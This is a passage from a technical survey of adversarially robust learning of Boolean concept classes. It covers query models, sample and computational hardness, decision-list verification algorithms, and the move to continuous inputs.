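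With n = 1024, let f divide 630 of the bits into ten blocks of 63 and output 1 exactly when every block is in the Hamming code. A random input satisfies f with probability 64^(−10) = 2^(−60), but an attacker with ten flips can satisfy f from every input by correcting at most one bit in each block. So f and the constant function 0 have exact-in-the-ball risk 1 against each other, and a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0 whichever of the two is true. By the two-candidate inequality, any learner has an average risk of essentially 1/2 or more on at least one of them.

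Ordinary learning of this class is easy. A learner that outputs "always 0" unless it sees a positive example needs only (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples under any distribution. In general, f uses log₂ n blocks, and its probability of being true is at most (2·log₂ n / n)^(log₂ n), which is smaller than the inverse of any polynomial. With t blocks, the same construction shows that no learner can succeed with polynomially many examples at a budget of t, as long as t grows with n, however slowly. The ball count at the start of this section covers every constant budget, so constant budgets are exactly those at which every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently robustly learnable under uniform inputs.

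The class also has VC dimension 1, so bounding the VC dimension cannot guarantee robustness to log n flips. Gourdeau hoped for a similar measure that would characterise robust learnability under uniform inputs. Such a measure would have to depend on how the region where two rules differ is spread over the hypercube. A subcube or a k-CNF formula with tiny probability is hard to reach in log n flips, but every string is within log n flips of a codeword of f.

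### Halfspaces

The counterexample is not a halfspace, and it is still unknown whether halfspaces can be efficiently robustly learned against log n flips. They cannot be when the budget grows faster than log n. Gourdeau and colleagues call the log n case the most natural next step.

Some halfspaces, such as majority functions, are easy to learn robustly. A majority function outputs 1 when more than half of the variables in some fixed set of odd size are 1. Gourdeau shows that a learner can find it exactly under uniform inputs by measuring how strongly each variable correlates with the label. If bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, the correlation is at least √(2/(πn)) for variables in the set and zero for the others. With n = 1024, the gap is at least about 0.025, and about 150,000 examples are enough to classify every variable correctly with probability 99%. The learner then has the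 true rule, so it is robust to any number of flips. The same method works for halfspaces whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and whose threshold is 0.

These halfspaces are easy to learn because every relevant variable affects the output on a noticeable fraction of inputs. In a conjunction of 27 variables, by contrast, each variable affects the output on only about one input in 67 million. A general halfspace can give large weights to a few variables and small weights to many others. The regions where two such halfspaces differ need not be subcubes or have short formulas, so the arguments for decision lists do not apply.

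Two papers come close to this problem, but neither bounds the number of examples needed to learn a halfspace over bits when the attacker can flip log n of the bits. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, study halfspaces under uniform bits, but their adversary corrupts some of the training examples, not the test inputs. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) considers changes at test time, but for continuous inputs and Euclidean distance.

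## Letting the learner ask questions near its data

The lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples holds for learners that receive only random strings. Its proof uses samples in which every label is 0. A learner that could choose some strings itself might find one with label 1 much sooner.

### Membership queries

In a membership query, the learner chooses a string and asks for its true label. Kanade, in *Learning with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, describes a basic step that makes monotone conjunctions easy to learn: take a string with label 1, change one of its 1s to 0, and keep the change only if the label is still 1. The learner can start from the all-ones string, which satisfies every monotone conjunction. If n = 4 and the true rule is x₁ ∧ x₃, it asks about 0111 (label 0, so the first bit goes back to 1), 1011 (label 1, so the second bit stays 0), 1001 (label 0) and 1010 (label 1). The 1s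 in the final string, 1010, mark the variables in the true rule. The learner finds the exact rule with n queries and no random examples.

If literals may be negated, no string satisfies every conjunction, so the learner doesn't start with a string known to satisfy the target. Angluin (1988) proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* that exactly identifying a conjunction can then take 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries. A conjunction that mentions all n variables is true on only one string, so every answer is 0 until the learner asks about that string.

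The all-ones string may also mean nothing to the person labelling it. In the spam example, it is an email containing every word in the vocabulary. Baum and Lang's volunteers had this trouble with machine-made handwriting. Angluin mentions a related problem with X-rays of possible tumours, where the learner would have to produce a realistic simulated X-ray for each question.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore allow only local queries. A membership query is r-local if the queried string differs from some training example in at most r bits. Setting r = 0 gives ordinary learning from examples, and r = n removes the restriction. They give the example of a doctor who could not make sense of an invented medical record but may well be able to judge a real one with a few entries changed.

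A learner that can ask for the labels of one-bit changes to its data can learn a conjunction exactly once the sample contains a positive example. It flips each bit of that example in turn and sees which flips change the label. If the true rule is x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ and the example is 11001, only flipping the first or fourth bit changes the label, so the rule consists of x₁ and ¬x₄. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) uses the same step to recover the terms of certain DNF formulas one by one. It also proves that local queries do not help with DNF formulas in general, even when the learner may flip up to n^0.99 bits of an example, because any algorithm that used them to learn under all distributions could be converted into one that needs no queries.

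### Why local membership queries do not raise the threshold

The robustness threshold of a class is the budget up to which polynomially many examples are enough to learn it robustly. For conjunctions under uniform inputs, the threshold is of order log n, and Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that it remains so when the learner can make local membership queries. For any budget ρ between 2 and n/4, a learner limited to 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries has an average risk of at least 15/256, or about 0.06, on some conjunctions, whatever the radius of the queries.

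The proof fixes two disjoint sets of 2ρ variables. Each set gives 2^(2ρ) conjunctions, because each variable can appear plain or negated, so there are 2^(4ρ) pairs with one conjunction from each set. The adversary picks a pair at random and makes one of the two conjunctions the true rule.

Suppose the learner sees a string with label 0. The string satisfies exactly one of the 2^(2ρ) conjunctions on the first set of variables, so the label rules out only that one. The same holds for the second set, so the string eliminates at most 2 · 2^(2ρ) pairs. This is true of both random examples and chosen queries, so the bound does not depend on the radius. After 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, at least a fraction 1 − 3/2^ρ of the pairs are still consistent with labels that are all 0, and this is at least 1/4 when ρ ≥ 2. When a pair is still consistent, the learner cannot tell which member is true,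 and the two-candidate inequality gives the bound.

The count can give a stronger result. If the learner sees q strings in total, counting both random examples and queries, a random pair survives with probability at least (1 − q/2^(2ρ))². For ρ = 10 and q = 131,072, this probability is 0.77 and the average risk is at least 0.31. The bound for 131,072 random examples without queries was 0.32, so replacing examples with queries gains almost nothing.

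The theorem limits examples and queries jointly. A learner with enough examples needs few queries, because it can find the rule from one positive example by querying its n one-bit flips. With n = 1024, ρ = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the learner can safely treat conjunctions of 28 or more literals as always 0. If the conjunction is shorter, 618 million examples include a positive one with probability 99%. The elimination learner needs about 3.3 billion examples for the same guarantee, because it must also see enough positive examples to eliminate every superfluous literal. Local membership queries reduce the number of examples by a factor of about five here, but that number still grows exponentially in ρ.

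The argument does not cover monotone conjunctions, since each set of variables gives only one of them. Gourdeau leaves open whether they need exponentially many local queries. They do not when the radius is n/2 + 1. Half of all random strings have at most n/2 zeros, so the learner soon draws one close enough to the all-ones string to run the n-query procedure there. The question remains open for much smaller radii.

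### Local equivalence queries

In an equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis and is told either that it equals the true rule or a string on which the two differ, called a counterexample. Gourdeau and colleagues introduced a local version, in which the learner submits a hypothesis h and a training example x. An oracle (an idealised source of answers) either confirms that h agrees with the true rule on every string within λ flips of x or returns a string in that ball on which they disagree. With λ = n, this is the ordinary equivalence query. With λ = ρ, the learner finds out whether x is an exact-in-the-ball error of h, which it cannot determine from labelled examples alone.

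If λ is smaller than ρ, robust learning under all distributions is still impossible, however many queries the learner makes. Suppose D always produces the all-zeros string, and the true rule is either x₁ ∧ … ∧ x_ρ or the same conjunction with x_(ρ+1) added. Any string within λ flips of the all-zeros string has at most ρ − 1 ones, so both rules output 0 on it and the oracle gives the same answers for both. An attacker with ρ flips can set the first ρ bits to 1, where the two rules disagree. The robust risk of one rule against the other is therefore 1, so any learner's risk, averaged over the two rules, is at least 1/2.

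The same failure occurs in any class with two rules that agree throughout one ball of radius λ but differ somewhere else. Moving the centre of the ball one bit at a time towards a string where they differ eventually puts a disagreement exactly λ + 1 flips from the centre, within the attacker's reach. Parities are an exception because two different parities disagree within one flip of every string, so one example and at most n counterexamples at radius 1 identify a parity exactly. For the other classes, a learner that checks its hypothesis within nine flips has no guarantee against an attacker who can make ten, unless the distribution is restricted.

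When λ = ρ, the counting bound for ordinary learning also holds with robust risk in place of error. Queries let the learner find a rule in a finite class C that makes no error within distance ρ of any training example. A learner that outputs such a rule needs only (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) examples, for every distribution and every ρ.

### The algorithm for conjunctions

For conjunctions, Gourdeau and colleagues adapt the elimination learner:

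1. Draw m examples and start with the conjunction of all 2n literals.
2. Take an example x and ask whether the hypothesis agrees with the true rule on every string within ρ flips of x.
3. If the answer is a counterexample z, delete every literal that is false on z and ask about x again.
4. If the answer is a confirmation, move on to the next example.

As in ordinary elimination, the hypothesis can only err by outputting 0 where the true label is 1, so every counterexample is a positive string. At least one literal of the hypothesis must be false on that string, so the learner deletes at least one literal per counterexample.

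The learner never has to recheck a confirmed example. Deleting superfluous literals makes the hypothesis output 1 on more strings, but only on strings where the true rule also outputs 1, so the new hypothesis is right wherever the old one was. The learner therefore makes one confirming query per example, plus at most 2n queries that return counterexamples.

With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the class has 3^100 conjunctions and the sample size is 20 × (109.9 + 4.6), or about 2,300 examples. The learner makes at most about 2,500 queries in total, and the maximum is nearer 2,400 because the first positive string always deletes exactly half of the literals. These figures are the same whether one flip is allowed or 50.

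With these queries, the learner can settle cases that no amount of data could. If x₁ and x₂ always agree in the data and the true rule is x₁, one query with ρ = 1 at any example returns a string with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the learner deletes x₂ from its hypothesis.

The table compares the three kinds of access for conjunctions with n = 1024, ρ = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The first two rows assume uniform inputs, and the last row holds for any distribution.

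| Access | Examples that are enough | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples only | 3.3 billion | none |
| With local membership queries | 618 million | 1,024 |
| With local equivalence queries, λ = 10 | 11,300 | 12,300 |

The number of queries cannot be much lower. Gourdeau proves that for budgets of at least 2, there is a distribution under which any learner for conjunctions receives at least (n − 1)/2 counterexamples on average. For n = 100, that is about 50, compared with at most 101 for the algorithm above.

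### Decision lists, halfspaces and other classes

For other classes, Gourdeau and colleagues use algorithms from online learning, where strings arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. An algorithm has mistake bound M if it makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that some rule in the class labels correctly. Each counterexample from a local equivalence query is a string that the current hypothesis mislabels, so an algorithm with mistake bound M receives at most M counterexamples.

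The best possible M is the Littlestone dimension of the class. In a binary tree with a string at each internal node and branches labeled 0 and 1, each path from the root to a leaf assigns labels to the strings along it. The Littlestone dimension is the largest depth d of a complete tree in which every such path matches some rule in the class. An adversary can force d mistakes by walking down the tree and always declaring the prediction wrong. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes. It keeps the set of rules that fit the data so far and predicts the label whose matching rules have the larger Littlestone dimension. The dimension lies between the VC dimension and log₂|C|, so for conjunctions it is between n and 1.6n. It can be far below log₂|C|. For example, there are 2ⁿ singletons, the rules that output 1 on exactly one string, but their Littlestone dimension is 1.

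Unlike the elimination learner, a general online algorithm may lose its agreement at one example while fixing another, so it has to recheck the sample after each counterexample. This gives Gourdeau and colleagues a bound of about m·M queries. They calculate m from the number of rules in the class, but this is not quite justified for the Standard Optimal Algorithm, because its hypotheses can lie outside the class.

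Angluin's method of replacing an equivalence query with a test on random examples avoids both difficulties. The learner tests each hypothesis on fresh examples, making one local equivalence query on each, and stops once a hypothesis passes on (1/ε)·ln((M + 1)/δ) examples in a row. A hypothesis with robust risk above ε passes them all with probability at most δ/(M + 1), and there are at most M + 1 hypotheses, so the learner returns such a hypothesis with probability at most δ. It uses at most ((M + 1)/ε)·ln((M + 1)/δ) examples and as many queries, whatever the form of the hypotheses.

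A standard online algorithm for 1-decision lists works well here. It starts with all 4n + 2 possible items on level 1, the highest level. These are the items of the form "if this literal is true, output b" and the two constant outputs. To label a string, the algorithm uses the first satisfied item on the highest level that has one. If the label is wrong, it moves that item down one level. The j-th item of the true list never moves below level j, because any string it mislabels also satisfies an earlier item of the true list, and the algorithm would have used that item, which is on a higher level. If the true list has L tests and a default, the algorithm makes at most (4n + 2)(L + 1) mistakes.

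With n = 100, L = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 4,422 mistakes and about 1.15 million examples, with one query per example. It holds for any distribution and any budget. For k-decision lists the items are conjunctions of at most k literals, and the bound grows like nᵏ·L, up to logarithmic factors. Without queries, the proven bounds for k = 2 had a degree in the thousands.

For halfspaces with integer weights, Gourdeau and colleagues use Winnow, an online algorithm that multiplies or divides weights after each mistake. If the absolute values of the weights and the threshold add up to at most W, Winnow makes on the order of W²·log n mistakes. This bound is useful for rules such as "at least eight of these ten literals", where W = 18 and the other variables affect the bound only through log n. For long decision lists the bound is too large to be useful, because writing them as halfspaces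 takes weights that double with each test.

### What separates the two kinds of query

Singletons, the rules that output 1 on a single string, show how much stronger local equivalence queries can be than membership queries. Let n = 1000 and ρ = 3, and let D always produce the same string x. The true rule outputs 1 only on a string chosen at random from the 167 million within three flips of x. A hypothesis that differs from the true rule anywhere in this ball has risk 1. A million membership queries find the special string with probability 0.6%, so the learner's average risk stays above 0.99. With one local equivalence query at radius 3, the learner can propose "always 0" at x and receive the special string, which is the only possible counterexample.

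Gourdeau proves that once ρ grows with n, no learner can efficiently learn singletons under all distributions from local membership queries, but a learner with local equivalence queries at radius ρ can. Ordinary learning has no such gap because random examples can replace equivalence queries. They soon expose any hypothesis with substantial error. A robust error, however, can occur on a single string that D never produces, so random examples may not expose it.

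The number of queries also depends on how the oracle chooses counterexamples. If the learner may propose only singletons, an unhelpful oracle can keep returning the string the learner has just proposed, and each answer eliminates only one candidate. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that random counterexamples let the learner finish quickly. The proposed singleton and the true one differ on only two strings, so each counterexample is the true string with probability 1/2. For finite classes and ordinary equivalence queries, they prove that a learner that proposes only rules from the class needs, on average, a number of queries proportional to the Littlestone dimension, provided the choice of counterexample treats the hypothesis and the true rule symmetrically.

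A query radius λ larger than the attacker's budget ρ can increase the number of queries the learner needs. Suppose the true rule is one of 1,024 single variables, D always produces the all-zeros string and ρ = 1. At λ = 1, if the learner queries "always 0", the oracle must return the string whose only 1 is at the relevant variable, so one query identifies the rule. At λ = n, Gourdeau shows that the oracle can choose counterexamples that each rule out at most half of the remaining candidates, so the learner may need ten queries.

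### Who could answer the queries

Kanade notes that human experts could plausibly answer membership queries, but that an equivalence oracle is harder to simulate. This is also true of a local equivalence oracle. With n = 100 and ρ = 3, each ball contains 166,751 strings, so checking every string in the balls around 2,290 examples would take about 380 million labels.

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest adversarial training as an approximate substitute for the oracle. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches near each training example for an altered input that the current model gets wrong, and the learner adds that input to the training data.

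First, the search can miss a counterexample that exists. If it does so half the time, at random, doubling the sample and rechecking every example at the end restores the guarantee. But an attack algorithm is more likely to miss the same kinds of error every time, and then more data does not help. The search can also be computationally hard.

Second, adversarial training usually gives the altered input the label of the original, while the exact-in-the-ball risk uses the true rule's label for the altered input. Copying the original label can make a correct hypothesis wrong. Suppose the learner already has the true rule x₁ ∧ ¬x₄, and the attack starts from 11001, which has label 1. It finds 01001, on which the hypothesis outputs 0. If the elimination learner treats this as a positive example, it deletes x₁. The attack then finds 11011, and the learner deletes ¬x₄. This leaves the empty conjunction,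 which outputs 1 on every input. Copied labels are safe only if no example lies within ρ flips of a string with a different true label. Otherwise, someone who knows the true rule or can measure the outcome has to label each string the attack finds.

Users of a deployed model can also supply counterexamples by flagging its mistakes, which is one of the settings Braverman and colleagues have in mind. With two possible labels, a flag reveals the correct one. But if users flag nothing, the hypothesis may still be wrong on some string within the attacker's reach.

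For a conjunction, the learner can avoid most of this work if its sample contains a positive example. It can then ask an expert to label the n strings that differ from that example in one bit, and the answers determine the conjunction exactly. It needs an equivalence oracle only when every example is negative, to find out whether the attacker can reach a positive string.

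## Judging the running time of learning and of checking

The bounds so far are on the number of examples and queries. The definition of efficient robust learning that Gourdeau and colleagues use also requires a hypothesis that can be evaluated in polynomial time, but it doesn't limit how long the learner may take to find it. In practice this time matters, and so does the time needed to check whether an attacker can change the hypothesis's answer by altering a given input.

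### Learning conjunctions and decision lists

For conjunctions, learning takes little more time than reading the data. With n = 1024, ρ = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and uniform inputs, 3.1 billion examples (about 400 gigabytes) are enough to learn a monotone conjunction robustly. The elimination learner reads them once and skips every example with label 0. If the true rule has 27 variables, only about 23 examples have label 1, and the learner checks at most 1,024 variables for each.

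Learning decision lists takes more computation. Rivest's greedy algorithm can keep two counters for each test, one for the remaining examples with label 0 that pass it and one for those with label 1. A test is usable when exactly one of its counters is zero. With n = 1024, every example passes 524,800 of the tests with one or two literals, so the algorithm updates that many counters when it adds or removes an example. For m examples and tests of at most k literals, the running time is of order m·nᵏ. For fixed k, this is polynomial in n whenever m is, and m is polynomial in n for budgets of order log n under log-Lipschitz distributions.

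Above that budget, the lower bound on examples rules out a fast learner, because reading each example takes at least one step. So for these classes, the only obstacle to fast learning is the number of examples needed.

### A class that is hard only to compute

For other classes, a modest sample determines a robust rule, but no fast algorithm can find it. In a 2019 paper, extended in 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues showed how to build such a class from any class that can be learned from few examples but not in reasonable time.

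The construction repeats each bit of an n-bit input 2ρ + 1 times in a row and adds the correct label as the last bit. With ρ = 1, the string 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. The new true rule takes the majority value of each block, applies the old rule c to the result and ignores the last bit.

Ordinary learning is now trivial, because the rule "output the last bit" has zero error and the learner needs no examples to find it. But the attacker can flip the last bit, which makes this rule wrong on every input.

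A fast robust learner for the encoded problem would give a fast ordinary learner for C:

1. Draw labelled examples of the original problem.
2. Encode each one, including the last bit, which is possible because the labels of training examples are known.
3. Run the robust learner on the encoded examples to get a hypothesis h′.
4. To label a new string x, encode it with 0 as the last bit, whatever its true label, and output the answer of h′.

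The string in step 4 is at most one flip from the correct encoding of x, so the attacker could have produced it. If h′ has robust risk below ε, it labels this string correctly for all but an ε fraction of inputs. The last bit is always 0 in step 4, so it carries no information, and h′ must have solved the original problem.

This argument works for both definitions of robust risk. An attacker with ρ flips cannot change the majority of any block, so the true label stays the same throughout the ball around every input.

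A learner with unlimited time needs few examples. It can decode them by majority and search C for a rule that fits, so the number of examples given by the counting bound for ordinary learning of C is enough for any value of ρ.

A pseudorandom function family shows how wide the gap between sample size and running time can be. The family has one function for each secret key, and no fast algorithm without the key can tell these functions from random ones. Suppose keys and inputs have 128 bits and each function outputs one bit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 930 examples are enough, but a brute-force search may have to try up to 2^128 keys. To protect against ten flips, the encoding has 21 × 128 + 1 = 2,689 bits. Any fast learner then has a robust risk of about 1/2 or more, which is no better than guessing.

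Queries may not help either. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the encoded problem stays hard with membership queries if C is hard to learn with them, as pseudorandom functions are. Local equivalence queries at radius ρ add nothing when ρ is constant, because the true label is the same throughout the ball around a training example. The learner can therefore find any counterexample itself by evaluating its hypothesis on the polynomially many strings in the ball.

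The construction depends on an unusual distribution, in which the last bit always equals the label and strings with a mixed block never occur, so the distribution is not log-Lipschitz. Under log-Lipschitz distributions with constant α, the same gap cannot arise at a constant budget, because a fast ordinary learner run with a smaller error target is also a fast robust learner.

### What the hardness rests on

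The 2019 version of the paper assumed only that some class is hard to PAC-learn in the worst case, meaning that every fast algorithm fails on some rule, which may differ between algorithms. The 2021 version assumes average-case hardness, meaning that all fast algorithms fail on rules drawn at random from one known distribution. The reduction preserves either kind of hardness because it turns each rule in C into one encoded rule.

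The stronger assumption makes the result comparable to those based on cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that one-way functions are enough to construct classes that are hard to learn on average, but that researchers believe worst-case hardness of learning is not enough to construct one-way functions. Servedio explains that hardness results covering every form of hypothesis generally rest on average-case assumptions, while those for a particular form can rest on assumptions like P ≠ NP.

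The extra bit that reveals the label comes from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018). The paper constructs a task with real-valued inputs that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Learning it robustly takes only polynomially many examples but exponentially many statistical queries. A statistical query returns an average over the distribution, such as the probability that x₁ = 1 and the label is 1, with a small error. Most standard learning algorithms need only such averages. Gaussian elimination is an exception, and it learns parities quickly even though they are hard to learn from statistical queries. A lower bound on statistical queries is therefore strong evidence that a task is hard, but it does not rule out every fast algorithm.

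The same paper proves that if every task in a family has a robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of classifiers is enough to find one. This is consistent with the lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples for monotone conjunctions, even though there are only 2ⁿ of them, because the two results define risk differently. Bubeck and colleagues use the original label as the correct answer for the altered input, so a learner can compute the loss on its sample. The lower bound concerns the exact-in-the-ball risk, which depends on labels of strings outside the sample.

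Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the query model with a standard cryptographic assumption. The learner has to tell random strings from the output of a generator, which can be recognised only with a secret key. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, observed that the robust classifier for this task is fast only when the adversary can flip at most a constant number of bits. The key works only on unaltered outputs, so the classifier has to try every string in the ball around its input.

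Degwekar and colleagues built a task on m bits with a fast classifier that withstands m/8 flips, and proved that no fast learner can find a useful robust classifier if one-way functions exist. For 2,689 bits, m/8 is 336 flips, while the repetition code in the example above withstands only ten, because eleven flips in one block are enough to change a decoded bit. Gourdeau and colleagues note that their own construction can also withstand a constant fraction of flips if it replaces repetition with a better error-correcting code, as Degwekar and colleagues do.

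Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task with a fast robust classifier but no fast way to learn one yields a one-way function. They would be surprised if natural tasks such as image classification produced cryptography, so they suggest that where a robust classifier exists for such a task, a fast learning algorithm probably exists too but is undiscovered. However, they define a task as hard only if a single fast attack defeats every fast learner. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack for each learner, and the converse would not apply.

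### Checking a rule at one input

A learned rule h can be checked at an input x by testing whether any string within ρ flips of x gets a different output. If h(x) is the correct label, such a string makes x an error under the constant-in-the-ball risk. Running this check on random labelled inputs estimates the risk. If h labels 459 of these inputs in a row correctly and they all pass the check, the risk is below 1% with 99% confidence.

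Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call this problem "minimum change required" in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They use it to compare how easily people can explain the decisions of different kinds of model, since the smallest change that reverses a decision is one kind of explanation. Trying every string in the ball works for any model but soon becomes impractical as ρ grows.

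For 1-decision lists the check takes one pass. It first simplifies the list by deleting repeated literals and ending the list at any test that is always true when reached. To make x exit at a particular test, the attacker has to make that test's literal true and all the earlier ones false. This takes one flip for each earlier literal that is true on x, plus one if the test's own literal is false. The fewest flips that change the prediction is the smallest such count over all tests whose output differs from h(x), including the default.

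The list "if x₁, output 0; else if x₂, output 1; else if x₃, output 1; else output 0" outputs 0 on the input 101, which exits at the first test. Exiting at the second test takes two flips, because x₁ must become 0 and x₂ must become 1. Exiting at the third takes one flip, of x₁, because x₂ is already 0 and x₃ is already 1. The nearest string with output 1 is therefore 001.

Barceló and colleagues prove that the check takes polynomial time for a larger class, decision diagrams that test each variable at most once on any path. The check is also fast for halfspaces, because it only has to test the attacker's best change, which is to flip the ρ bits that move the weighted sum furthest towards the other side of the threshold. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks.

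### Two literals per test make the check NP-hard

The check becomes hard for 2-decision lists, by a reduction from vertex cover. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most ρ vertices is NP-complete.

Each vertex v has a variable x_v, where x_v = 1 means that v is in the set. Each edge between u and v has a test "if ¬x_u ∧ ¬x_v, output 0", and the default output is 1. A string gets output 1 exactly when no edge has both endpoints at 0, so the vertices set to 1 form a vertex cover. The all-zeros string has output 0 if the graph has any edges. Starting from that string, each flip adds one vertex to the set, so the attacker can change the output within ρ flips exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size at most ρ.

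For a triangle, the list is

if ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, output 0; else if ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, output 0; else if ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, output 0; else output 1.

The string 000 has output 0. Flipping any one bit leaves the output at 0, because 100 meets the condition of the third test, 010 that of the second and 001 that of the first. Flipping two bits can change the output, since 110 meets none of the conditions and gets output 1. This matches the triangle, which has no vertex cover of size one but has one of size two.

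Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that the problem is NP-hard for decision lists. They reduce from hitting set, which asks for a small set that shares an element with every set in a given family. Their reduction starts from the all-ones string. When every set in the family has two elements, the reduction produces the list above with 0 and 1 exchanged in the inputs and outputs. If the tests may be arbitrarily long, the problem is also W[2]-hard in the number of flips, which is strong evidence that no algorithm has a running time of some function of ρ times a fixed power of the list's size.

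With three literals per test, it is hard to decide whether the output ever changes, even with unlimited flips. A 3-DNF formula becomes a decision list if each term is a test with output 1 and the default output is 0. The list always outputs 1 exactly when the formula is a tautology, and deciding this is coNP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues use this reduction for decision lists, and *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) contains a similar one for DNF formulas. With two literals per test, the question with unlimited flips reduces to 2-SAT, which has a fast algorithm, so any hardness for 2-decision lists comes from limiting the number of flips.

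### A search that is fast for small budgets

For small budgets, a branching search avoids trying the whole ball. For each test T whose output differs from h(x), the search looks for a nearby string that exits at T:

1. Flip the variables that T needs to be different.
2. If no earlier test is true on the current string, the string exits at T and the search has found a change.
3. Otherwise, pick an earlier test that is true. At least one of its literals must become false, so try each of its variables in turn, leaving out those that T fixes and those already flipped. Return to step 2 for each.
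4. Give up on a branch when it would need more than ρ flips.

The search finds a change whenever one exists. Suppose a string z within ρ flips of x exits at T. If a test before T is true on the current string, it is false on z, so the two strings differ on one of that test's variables. One branch flips that variable, which brings the string one step closer to z. After at most ρ flips, the search reaches z or another string that exits at T.

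On the triangle with a budget of 1, the first test is true on 000, so the search tries 100 and 010. Both still satisfy a test, and there are no flips left, so no change exists within one flip. With a budget of 2, the search continues from 100, where the third test is true, and flips x₂ to reach 110.

If every test has at most k literals, each step has at most k branches, and the search for one test T has at most about k^ρ branches. Ordyniak and colleagues give essentially this algorithm and bound its running time by a constant times k^ρ·S², where S is the size of the list. The table compares the number of branches with the size of the ball for n = 1024.

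| Budget ρ | Strings in the ball | Branches, k = 2 | Branches, k = 3 | Branches, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 million | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| 10 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10⁴¹ | 1 million | 3.5 billion | 95 trillion |

For a list of 1,000 two-literal tests and ten flips, the whole check evaluates at most about two billion tests, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

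When ρ = log₂ n, the number of branches k^ρ equals n^(log₂ k), which is polynomial for fixed k (n for k = 2 and n² for k = 4). The check therefore runs in polynomial time for budgets up to order log n, the same order as for learning. For larger budgets, up to about n/2, no polynomial-time check exists for 2-decision lists under the exponential-time hypothesis, the common assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time.

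A quicker check is sometimes enough to show that an input x is safe. If d of the tests before T are true on x and no two of them share a variable, an attacker needs at least d flips to reach T, because each flip can make at most one of them false. If d exceeds ρ for every T with a different output, ρ flips cannot change the output. This check can miss safe inputs. In the triangle, every two edges share a vertex, so the check gives a lower bound of one flip, although the attacker needs two.

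### Comparing two known rules

The exact-in-the-ball risk requires comparing h with the true rule c. The same search can be adapted if c is available as a decision list, for example because h is a shortened version of it. The strings that exit h at position i and c at position j are those that satisfy a k-CNF formula. For each pair of positions with different outputs, the search branches on a clause of this formula that is false on the current string. For 1-decision lists, the formula is a conjunction of literals, so it is enough to count the literals that are false on x.

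For example, the rules x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ and x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ disagree only on strings that satisfy x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄. The string 11001 fails only the x₃ condition, so flipping its third bit gives a string on which the rules disagree. A program that is given the true rule can answer local equivalence queries this way, and it runs in polynomial time when k is fixed and the budget is of order log n.

### Majority votes and hard-to-find attacks

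The robust learners of Montasser and colleagues and of Hanneke and Shaeiri output majority votes, which are harder to check than single rules. For a vote of s decision lists with up to m tests each, the algorithm of Ordyniak and colleagues tries every combination of tests at which the altered input could exit the s lists. This multiplies the running time by m^s, which is 10¹⁵ for 15 lists of ten tests. Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of flips even when each list has one test of two literals and a default, so a search as fast as the one for single lists is unlikely to exist. Votes of single-literal rules are easier to check because they are halfspaces, so it is enough to flip the most influential bits.

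An attacker faces the same search problem as the person who checks the rule, so the difficulty of that search can protect the rule. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes learning problems with a classifier that can be fooled by changing a few bits, but attackers with limited computing time seldom find the right changes. The paper also shows that any substantial protection of this kind requires some problems in NP to be hard. Decision lists with short tests have no such protection against an attacker with a logarithmic budget, because an attacker who knows the list can run the branching search and find a harmful change whenever one exists.

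## Learning robust rules from continuous inputs

When the inputs are measurements instead of yes-or-no features, an attacker can change all of them slightly. In a photograph, for example, the attacker can change every pixel's brightness by an amount too small to notice. An input x is now a point with d real coordinates, and an attacker with radius r can move it to any point within Euclidean distance r.

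With Boolean inputs, a literal fixes the value of one variable. With continuous inputs, its counterpart is a range for one coordinate, such as 0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.5, and a conjunction of ranges is an axis-aligned box. Each end of a range defines a halfspace, so a box in d dimensions is an intersection of at most 2d halfspaces.

Every 1-decision list over bits is a halfspace, and halfspaces are also defined on real inputs. But a decision list that compares single real coordinates with thresholds may not be a halfspace. For example, "if x₁ ≥ 0, output 0; else if x₂ ≥ 0, output 1; else output 0" outputs 1 only on the quadrant where x₁ < 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, which is not a halfspace. A list with m such tests is a Boolean function of m halfspaces.

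### The distribution and the labels

Under the standard Gaussian distribution, the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Log-concave distributions have densities of the form e^(−U(x)) for a convex function U. They include the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any box or ball. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and subgaussian if its tails in every direction shrink at least as fast as those of some Gaussian.

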